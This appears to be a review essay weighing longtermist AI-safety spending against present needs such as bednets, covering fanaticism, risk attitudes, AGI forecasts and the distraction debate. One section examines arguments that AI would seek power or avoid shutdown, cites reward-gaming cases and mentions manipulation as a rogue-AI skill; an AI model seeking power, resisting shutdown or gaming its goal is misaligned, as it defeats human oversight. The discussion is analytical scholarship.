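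Thornley explains that Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of this objection, including ones based on arbitrary probabilities, outcomes nobody has thought of, and a dislike of unknown odds. They conclude that none defeats their argument. One problem with the objection is that bednets have unknown long-run effects too. A child who survives malaria may have descendants for thousands of years, and nobody can say what they will do. Someone who prefers bednets because of cluelessness therefore needs a further principle, such as going by the effects we can estimate when we can't estimate the rest. That rule is sensible for a charity but doesn't follow from expected value.

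Arguments for preventing extinction often assume that the long-term future will be good on average. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus thinks we are largely or completely ignorant about whether it will be. The future might contain enormous numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. This doubt weakens the case for saving future generations, but not the case for saving people alive today, most of whom plainly want to go on living.

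### Letting tiny chances decide

When we are unsure how long civilisation will last, the most hopeful possibility tends to account for most of its expected future length. Someone who sees a 1% chance that the risk of civilisation ending will fall permanently to one in a million per century should expect, on average, about 10,000 more centuries, nearly all of them from a scenario this person considers very unlikely.

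Tarsney finds the same pattern. Suppose we assign a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events will occur as rarely as once in a million years. Those chances alone make the existential-risk grant at least 47 times as good as the health grant. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will surround stars with computers running vast numbers of happy minds raises the figure to about 160 billion. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of such computers might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that these judgments are partly subjective.

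Critics call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value decide what we do. A child alive today will very probably die without treatment, yet a possibility that almost nobody expects to come true can outweigh her death. Tarsney estimates that the case for the existential-risk grant might depend on possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more hopeful assumptions, the health grant would win only if we ignored outcomes with a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more.

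The obvious remedy, ignoring any chance below some threshold, can mean ignoring a large risk made up of many small ones. Suppose a factory creates a million independent dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in town. If we ignore each of them, we ignore a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a deeper paradox. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or accept a 99% chance of saving ten thousand. Most people would take the second offer. Someone then keeps offering to multiply the number by ten again in return for another 1% cut in the chance. Each trade looks good, but after about 4,100 of them you have given up a certain rescue for a chance of about one in a billion billion of saving vastly more people. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse to save ten times as many people because the chance is slightly lower,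 or else deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Both options are uncomfortable, though many people would still rather refuse a trade than accept the final gamble.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, proves that any view has troubling implications if it would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people. Critics who say we have no such ways to help avoid these results, which makes the factual objections more important.

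Greaves and MacAskill use the paradoxes to suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical. They also reply that the chances in their argument may not be small enough for the charge of fanaticism to apply. For AI, this is plausible at the level of a government, since a treaty that cut the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point would not be a long shot. A private donation is closer to one. Tarsney defends a view on which we may sometimes ignore tiny chances, and considers choices like the one between the two grants borderline.

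### Caution on other people's behalf

Expected value is also neutral about risk, so a coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth as much as a certain 50. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks we should be more careful when we gamble for others. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would help a pulled muscle moderately but cause moderate pain if the injury is a spasm. If we don't know how he feels about risk, Buchak says, we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. We can't ask future people how they feel about risk, so she concludes that we should give much more weight to the worst outcomes in decisions that mainly affect them.

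Richard Pettigrew argues that humanity's survival is a gamble, because the future could be wonderful or terrible. In his simplified model, a very cautious total utilitarian should therefore support voluntary human extinction. He offers this result as a reason to distrust how longtermists argue from abstract theories to priorities, and does not recommend extinction.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot support such a conclusion. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a well-being of 5. We can leave them there or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are cautious and weight a chance by its square, so a one-half chance of 11 is worth a quarter of 11, or 2.75, to each of them. Each would rather keep the 5, even though the toss is certain to raise their total from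 10 to 11.

If we respect what each of the two people wants, we must reject the coin toss, even though a total utilitarian knows it will turn out better. If we add up their well-being first and apply caution only to the total, we toss the coin against both their wishes. Pettigrew's argument requires adding up first, so it can't be defended as respecting anyone's attitude to risk. Starting with each person's own attitude avoids this problem, but Mogensen argues that this approach fails when our choice also determines who will exist.

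That last difficulty doesn't arise for people alive now, whom we can ask. But their caution might affect the result less than one would expect. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk of death below about 97%. If everyone weighted chances as Afryea and Beom-seok do, the limit would fall to about 83%. Most people would surely refuse a risk that high, which suggests that they object to more than the odds.

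### Whether AI is an exception

In Tarsney's model, a lasting influence on AI requires that the better outcome persist once we bring it about, and that the worse one would have persisted otherwise. Most reforms do not meet the second condition. If one generation does not abolish a cruel practice, a later one may. Tarsney therefore suggests that changes to institutions and values are probably easier to undo or replace than the prevention of extinction.

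According to the lock-in argument, AI could remove this difference. If a ruling AI kept its original values for as long as civilisation lasted, as Greaves and MacAskill think it might, whoever influenced those values would have had the right kind of lasting effect.

But this shows only that a difference would last if somebody made it. Tarsney notes that some features of society may be about to become permanent without our knowing enough to identify them. A safety researcher may be confident that the first superintelligence will matter enormously but have little idea whether today's methods will apply to it. And if a rival company would have built the same safeguards a year later, before anything became permanent, the researcher's work makes no lasting difference.

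Another doubt is whether AI would try to take control at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument that it would. According to this argument, power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals may all seek it. Thorstad agrees that power is useful, but says the argument needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money is also useful for most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of getting caught.

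AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks these systems are too simple for us to learn much from them about language models, which understand a good deal about morality. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still behave differently when it is working on a long task by itself.

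Thorstad's objection to the mathematical version of the argument is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Being switched off leaves an agent with a single outcome for ever, so most assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most assignments favour going to Dreamland. If we doubt that real AIs would go there, we should also doubt that we can learn what they want by counting reward assignments. Suppose Thorstad could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values Thorstad gives these four options would rank one of the crimes highest, but that doesn't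 mean Thorstad came close to being a criminal. The theorem doesn't account for training, which selects some goals over others.

Thorstad points out that many longtermists consider AI the greatest existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk weaken the case for longtermism and make poverty and global health relatively more attractive. How much they weaken it depends on how many future lives there would be. Suppose someone with these doubts lowers Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%. On the lowest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁴, spending on AI safety would still save 10 lives per $100, 400 times as many as bednets. At a constant 10% risk of extinction per century, it would save 0.01 lives per $100, fewer than bednets.

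Longtermists can also say that their case never needed proof that AI will seek catastrophic power. Thorstad shows that certain arguments fail to establish that it will, and one can accept this without being 99.9% sure that it won't. But the lower the probability longtermists rely on, the more their case depends on tiny chances.

The critique also does not address the scenario in which a person uses AI to take control, which does not require the AI to have ambitions of its own. If Thorstad is right that advanced systems will understand what people want from them, and they also follow orders, they would be more useful to a would-be dictator. Limits on who may command such systems would then matter more than research into the systems' own goals. The case for those limits does not depend on forecasts about the far future, because people alive today would be the first to live under the dictator.

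## How AI timelines change the comparison

If superintelligence arrives soon, people alive today would be the first to live under any dictator armed with it. If it takes a century, the case for preventing that or any other AI catastrophe has to rest mostly on the interests of people not yet born.

### What the forecasts date

One of the most careful recent forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical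 tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. These dates all assume that AGI arrives this century. Because the experts gave that an 80% chance, their figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

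The panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower milestone. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. All three groups expected the record to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already published a score of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

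Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd, who has served on the institute's panel, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have forecast well.

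Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which is a reason not to bring every other date forward by decades too. The panel's definition of AGI covers every office job, so it is closer to an economic milestone than to a mathematics test. The panel's date of 2050 is probably too late, though nobody can say by how much.

Other forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks the dates named people have given. During 2025 only Todd moved to an earlier date, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This is a reason to distrust small changes, because a forecaster who can tell which way next year's evidence will move the date should move it now.

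A later update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also moved its timelines slightly earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could reach that point years before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants.

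A catastrophe could come soon after any of these milestones or long after. An automated coder might speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within months. Or companies might have AGI for a long time before anyone gives it enough power to be dangerous. To estimate the danger to people alive now, we need to guess the length of this delay as well as the date of the milestone.

### How many people alive now would still be here

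Suppose a government can cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If one in 40 of those remaining dies each year, as in Bostrom's timing model, then 8.2 billion × e^(−t/40) of them would still be alive if the danger arrived after t years. Multiplying that by 0.001 gives the expected number of them the cut would save.

| Years until the danger | People alive now who are still living | Of those, expected number saved |
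| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 88% | 7.2 million |
| 20 | 61% | 5.0 million |
| 40 | 37% | 3.0 million |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 million |

At the panel's median date of 2050, the figure would be about 4.5 million. The table assumes a constant death rate, so it understates how many people will survive the first few years and overstates how many will survive a century. About 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the population, because most people are still fairly young. About 96% of people alive now would still be alive in five years, which raises the first figure to 7.9 million. In 100 years, only a few of today's small children would be left unless medicine improves a great deal.

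When the danger arrives hardly matters to someone who counts everyone who may ever live. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the same cut in risk saves 100 billion lives in expectation, whether the danger is five years away or a hundred.

Timelines can also determine whether a donor who counts only the living should prefer AI safety to bednets. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of careful spending would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. If the risk is 1%, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would cost $10 billion, assuming each further billion removes as much risk as the first. Bednets at $4,000 a life would save 2.5 million people for the same money, so AI safety saves more of the living only if the danger arrives within about 48 years. If the risk is 10%, the same cut costs $1 billion, and AI safety saves more at every date in the table. If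 the risk is 0.1%, bednets save more whenever the danger arrives.

Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) made the political version of this point. The best-known forecast at the time gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander doubted that talk of the long term added much to the case for AI safety because, as his heading "In The Very Short Run, We're All Dead" suggests, AI could soon kill people who are alive today.

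### What prevention is worth to people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered diseases or nuclear war at 17% or more over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of being killed in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

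One proposal is a ten-year programme for the US government that would cost less than $400 billion and is assumed to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is more than the programme costs.

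Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to make the test hard. They think a cut in risk of half a percentage point is more realistic. With that cut, and with lives valued at $11.8 million each and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

On the cautious assumptions, the benefit would be worth about $328 billion if it came after 20 years instead of ten, and the programme would fail the test. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the critical period for AI may be more than a decade away. With their preferred half-point cut, the programme would still pass easily.

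The analysis is weaker evidence about AI in particular than it appears to be. They itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics. They do not say how much of the reduction in risk comes from each part, and they call their estimates for AI the most speculative of the three. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that the $10 billion is the best value in the programme, though it could easily be.

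In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Policymakers value an American life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head (about $85,000).

How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP, s, satisfies

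s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With a deliberately low η of 0.01, a 1% risk and a V of 180, spending comes to about 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model's baseline, the best policy is to spend much more, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if nobody places any value on future generations. This baseline assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of the ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones also varies how soon the danger comes.

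| Years until the danger | Best spending per year | Total, in years of GDP | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.8 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.62% |

When the danger is close, people should spend more each year, but they have fewer years to spend in and end up less safe.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1% is enough to make zero the best choice. Greaves and MacAskill use that cautious figure when they conclude that AI safety saves a trillion lives per $100, so at that level of risk the case for spending rests almost entirely on future people. Giving some weight to one future generation,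 equal in size to the present one, raises the best level of spending in Jones's baseline case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

These percentages show how much safety would be worth if people could buy it, but nobody knows how to spend 15.8% of American GDP, over $4 trillion a year, on making AI safe. Some of the cost might be growth given up by slowing AI down, just as most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost economic activity. The model's assumption about how much spending reduces risk is a guess, and a fairly pessimistic one, since spending a year and a half's worth of GDP removes only a third of a percentage point of risk.

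Neither analysis shows that AI safety spending saves more lives per dollar than bednets. An American agency will pay $7 million to save an American life, while a charity can save a child in a poor country for $4,000. AI safety spending can therefore be a better use of money for Americans than more road safety and still save far fewer people than the same money would in poor countries.

Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis should guide what longtermists ask of governments. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes, cut Social Security and medical care, and fund sealed colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject these policies. Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis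 would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that longtermists should commit to it in politics. Longtermists could try to persuade citizens to pay voluntarily, through their taxes, for projects that do little for the living, such as a refuge for survivors.

The compromise works best if the danger is near. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit that arrives in 100 years counts for about 5% of its value, and at 7%, about 0.1%. If most of the risk from AI lay a century away, a government that followed the standard method would do almost nothing about it, and the two policies would differ greatly. Citizens might still want to do more than the method allows, since many people think that human extinction would be especially terrible, apart from the number of deaths.

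### How long a delay is worth

Short timelines bring the two views together on spending but not on how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if superintelligence launches after t years, people alive now can expect

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years of life, where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1400), p₀ is today's risk, and r is the rate at which it falls. The first term is the life people get while they wait. The second is the life they get afterwards, if they are still alive and the launch does not kill them.

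Differentiating at t = 0 gives the condition for a short wait to be worthwhile:

p₀r > m₀(1 − p₀) − m₁.

The left side is how fast the risk is falling, and the right side is roughly the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. With a 20% risk, the right side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 0.0193. So waiting benefits existing people only while the risk falls by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year, which means a one-point reduction is worth a delay of about six months. Bostrom does not state this figure, but it follows from the model. The next table compares it with the delay a total utilitarian would accept on the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste".

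| Whose good counts, and assumptions | Longest delay worth accepting for one point less risk |
| --- | --- |
| Existing people, 20% risk | About 6 months |
| Existing people, 50% risk | About 10 months |
| Existing people, 20% risk, today's actual death rate | About 22 months |
| Everyone who may ever live | Over 10 million years |

The third row replaces the model's death rate of 2.5% a year with the present one of about 0.76%. This matters a good deal for realistic plans, such as a five-year pause that would lower the risk from 20% to 15%. Launching now gives existing people an average of 1,120 more years of life. The pause reduces this to about 1,055 at the model's death rate, so they should refuse it, but raises it to about 1,150 at today's rate, so they should accept. Bostrom's 2.5% is a reasonable average over the next few decades, but it makes a pause of a few years look considerably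 worse for the living than it would be.

Even the 22-month delay is millions of times shorter than the delay a total utilitarian would accept. Both views favour a pause while safety research is going well, but once progress slows to, say, a tenth of a percentage point a year, further waiting benefits only future generations.

Longer timelines do not change the six-month figure in this model. If superintelligence is 40 years away, only 37% of people now alive will live to gain from a safer launch or lose from a later one, so the gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion. The interests of present people therefore carry less weight relative to those of future people. In reality, the survivors would also be older by then, which would make them less willing to wait.

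Better medicine would make present people more willing to wait. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might then make sense, since it would carry no more risk of dying than a wait of under ten years does now. In *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's earlier model of AI and growth and finds that the case for accepting high risks also weakens if the economy can grow without advanced AI.

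A delay may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares the people who choose the launch date to a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but keeps putting it off. Repeated delays could happen even if everyone involved were consistent. If the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very ill, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then younger people with the same preference may have taken over. A total utilitarian could accept this for a very long time, but each generation would die before the launch.

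### Spending now or saving for later

A longtermist donor can pay for safety research today or invest the money for someone to spend later. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. If humanity may last for thousands or millions of centuries, it would be a remarkable coincidence for this one to matter most. Later people should also know more about what helps, much as we know more than anyone did in 1600. Both points favour patience. Häggström weighs patient against urgent longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism*, and thinks the danger from AI is a strong reason for urgency.

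The choice between saving and spending now depends largely on AI timelines. An investment that grows by 5% a year after inflation will more than triple by 2050. On the panel's figures, there is about a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. If a dollar will do as much good in 2050 as it does today, but none once AGI exists, saving does nearly twice as much good as spending now. For someone who puts that chance at only 10%, saving does about a third as much good as spending now. The example undervalues early research, which later researchers can build on, and may also undervalue saving, since money could still be useful in a crisis.

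Patience is also bad for present generations, because a fund that pays out after a hundred years will do almost nothing for them, however much it has grown.

Projects for present needs are also riskier if AI timelines are short, because AI may make them useless before they do much good. A new medical school might produce its first experienced doctors around 2040. If AI has made human doctors largely unnecessary by then, or has killed everyone, most of the money spent on the school will have been wasted.

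Bednets can keep people alive until superintelligence arrives, when it might greatly extend their lives. Suppose it arrives in ten years with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and otherwise brings the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom assumes. A child saved by a net today can then expect about 1,130 more years of life instead of about 60. The people saved by AI safety research would gain long lives too, so the comparison between nets and AI safety changes little. Both become much more valuable relative to causes that improve present lives without prolonging them.

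In "Longtermist Myopia", another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue that people who care about the far future may have good reason to be guided mostly by nearer effects, since we have much better evidence about those. In the case of AI, short timelines strengthen this argument. If the next ten years will determine who controls superintelligence, a longtermist can work on events in those ten years without having to predict the year 3000. With long timelines, the effects of today's work would have to survive many more elections, wars and inventions before anything became permanent. On either timeline, it could be hard to tell whether a given project was helping.

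### Living people who might reach the far future

Gustafsson and Kosonen point out in *Prudential Longtermism* that the far future might include some people alive today, as well as people not yet born. "Prudential longtermism" is their name for the view that our acts affect a given person's expected well-being mainly through the far future. If this is true of people alive now, then even someone who counts only existing people has reason to think about the far future.

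They take a 30-year-old who can expect to live another 50 years, and ask how likely anti-ageing medicine would have to be for most of that person's expected years to lie more than a century ahead. With no ageing, and the 0.13% yearly death rate of Americans aged about 30, life expectancy would be about 770 years, of which 93.7 would fall in the next hundred. If q is the probability that the treatment works for this person, most of the expected years lie beyond the next century when

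(770 − 93.7)q > 93.7q + 50(1 − q),

which is true if q is above about 8%. Gustafsson and Kosonen call this the weak form of the view. For the treatment to work for someone, it has to arrive while they are alive, so the timeline matters again. A 30-year-old could meet the 8% threshold if AI brought a cure for ageing at almost any time in the next few decades, but a 75-year-old would need it soon.

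On the strong form of the view, the far future matters overwhelmingly more to a person than the next century does. Gustafsson and Kosonen take this to require that the person expect at least 10,000 times as many years of life after the next century as during it. Anti-ageing medicine alone cannot provide that. Even if the treatment were certain to work, accidents and illness would keep the ratio below eight. To reach 10,000, the yearly risk of death would have to fall to one in a million or less. Freezing a brain until doctors can revive it doesn't remove this obstacle, because the revived person could still have a fatal accident.

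Uploading might solve this by having a computer simulate a scanned brain, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. Whether that benefits the person whose brain was scanned depends on whether the simulation is conscious and on what matters in survival. If an unbroken chain of memories is enough, with each stage remembering the one before, a million-year simulation could provide it. But if survival requires a direct connection, such as remembering one's present life, a simulation that cleared out old memories to make room for new ones would gradually lose that connection.

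Much of what a person can do now for their own far future is ordinary. They have to stay alive for the next few decades, support research into ageing, and hope that nobody launches a dangerous AI.

Bostrom's timing model already counts many years of life in the far future. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 more years on average, about 1,300 of those fall after the first century. Existing people would still accept shorter delays for safety than a total utilitarian would. Even if a successful launch gave them a million years each, so that the term m₁ in the condition for waiting almost vanished, lowering a 20% risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about six months.

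## Whether concern about far-future AI takes attention and money from present needs

When Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with bednets, they assume that a donor can spend each dollar only once. Some critics of longtermism make a similar assumption about public debate when they say that talk of distant or extreme dangers from AI draws attention, legislative effort and money away from people who are suffering now. This is true only if present needs get less than they would have without such talk, and large sums for AI safety alone don't show that they do.

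### AI ethics and AI safety

The claim that concern about far-future AI takes attention and money from present needs became prominent in 2023, in a quarrel between two groups of researchers. Those in "AI ethics" mostly study harms from existing systems, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while those in "AI safety" mostly study how to keep much more capable systems under human control. Scott Aaronson had joked in 2022 that the two groups "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. After two open letters about extreme AI risk in the spring of 2023, an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), who mostly works on AI safety himself, found that demands that the other side be quiet came overwhelmingly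 from AI ethics.

People often called the harms that AI ethicists study "near-term" and AI catastrophe "long-term". That made some sense in 2020, when the most ambitious forecast put transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were below ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the labels. An AI catastrophe in 2030 would kill people who are alive now, while some of the harms that ethicists study, such as damage to democracy, could last for generations.

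People who call this concern a "distraction" also assume that the danger deserves less attention than it gets. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and if she is right, any money spent on it is wasted. But if the risk is 10%, moving some effort towards it could be sensible even if other causes received less.

Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone gave future people the same weight. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and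 whether we could recover from its failures. The models had to infer the roughly 40% of value judgments that guests left unstated, so the analysis may have missed some differences in values.

### AlgorithmWatch's argument

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the social effects of algorithms, has made one of the strongest cases that concern about far-future AI distracts from present needs. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter and that work on present and future harms could in theory be complementary. They think the two stop being complementary once longtermists multiply small chances of extinction by the number of people in all future generations, because an official who reasons this way will always have something more important to do than enforce anyone's rights.

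Loi and colleagues also think the focus on extinction suits AI companies, because safety research makes a company look responsible, whereas rules about present harms could cost it money. As evidence of influence, they cite the $336 million that Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety research and the fact that its fellowship programme placed someone with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

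Their point about multiplication is correct for anyone who accepts everything that Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate implies. But Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and under that method preventing a present harm can easily take priority if it is cheap to do.

Another reply is that many measures address both present harms and far-future risks. Loi and colleagues give emotional manipulation of users as an example of a present danger that existential-risk research can crowd out. But Häggström describes manipulation as a key skill for a rogue AI, because an AI without robots would have to get humans to act for it. A regulator who tested how well a model manipulates people would therefore be working on both problems. Laws that make companies report serious incidents or admit outside auditors would also help with both.

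Work on present harms and work on existential risk overlap only partly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might reduce present harms without reducing existential risk. AlgorithmWatch's investigations into the working conditions of people who train AI probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover either. In cases like these, a regulator with a small staff has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk.

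### What alarming headlines do to readers

The best direct test of distraction concerns ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first and third used American participants, and the second was half American and half British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

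Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

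| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes went in the direction the distraction claim predicts. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The only change that was clearly significant after the correction, the rise of 0.18, went the other way. In the third experiment, all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

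This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants could worry more about everything because nobody asked them to divide a fixed amount of concern, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

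### Newsrooms and legislatures

In principle, attention to AI safety could either hurt or help AI ethics. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, more attention to safety leaves less for ethics. But alarm about extinction might persuade people that AI in general needs watching. AI ethics could then receive more attention than before, even if its share of a much larger total were smaller.

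Häggström describes two early attempts to test whether concern about far-future AI takes attention and resources from present needs. Grunewald (2023) looked at several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics after the open letters and found a substantial increase over the rest of that year. This increase is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had just made AI famous, and AI ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics.

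*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the claim that talk of existential risk distracts legislators into three steps, all of which would have to be true: legislators are focusing on future AI, talk of existential risk is the cause, and this focus gets in the way of dealing with present harms. It concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown.

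AlgorithmWatch's example of the Senate fellow shows that a longtermist funder had access to an important office. But of the nine forums on AI that Heinrich and the other three senators held in 2023, only one was about "doomsday scenarios", and others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The fellow may still have influenced what happened between the forums. Measuring that would require knowing what Heinrich's staff would otherwise have worked on, which nobody has studied.

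### Where the money has gone

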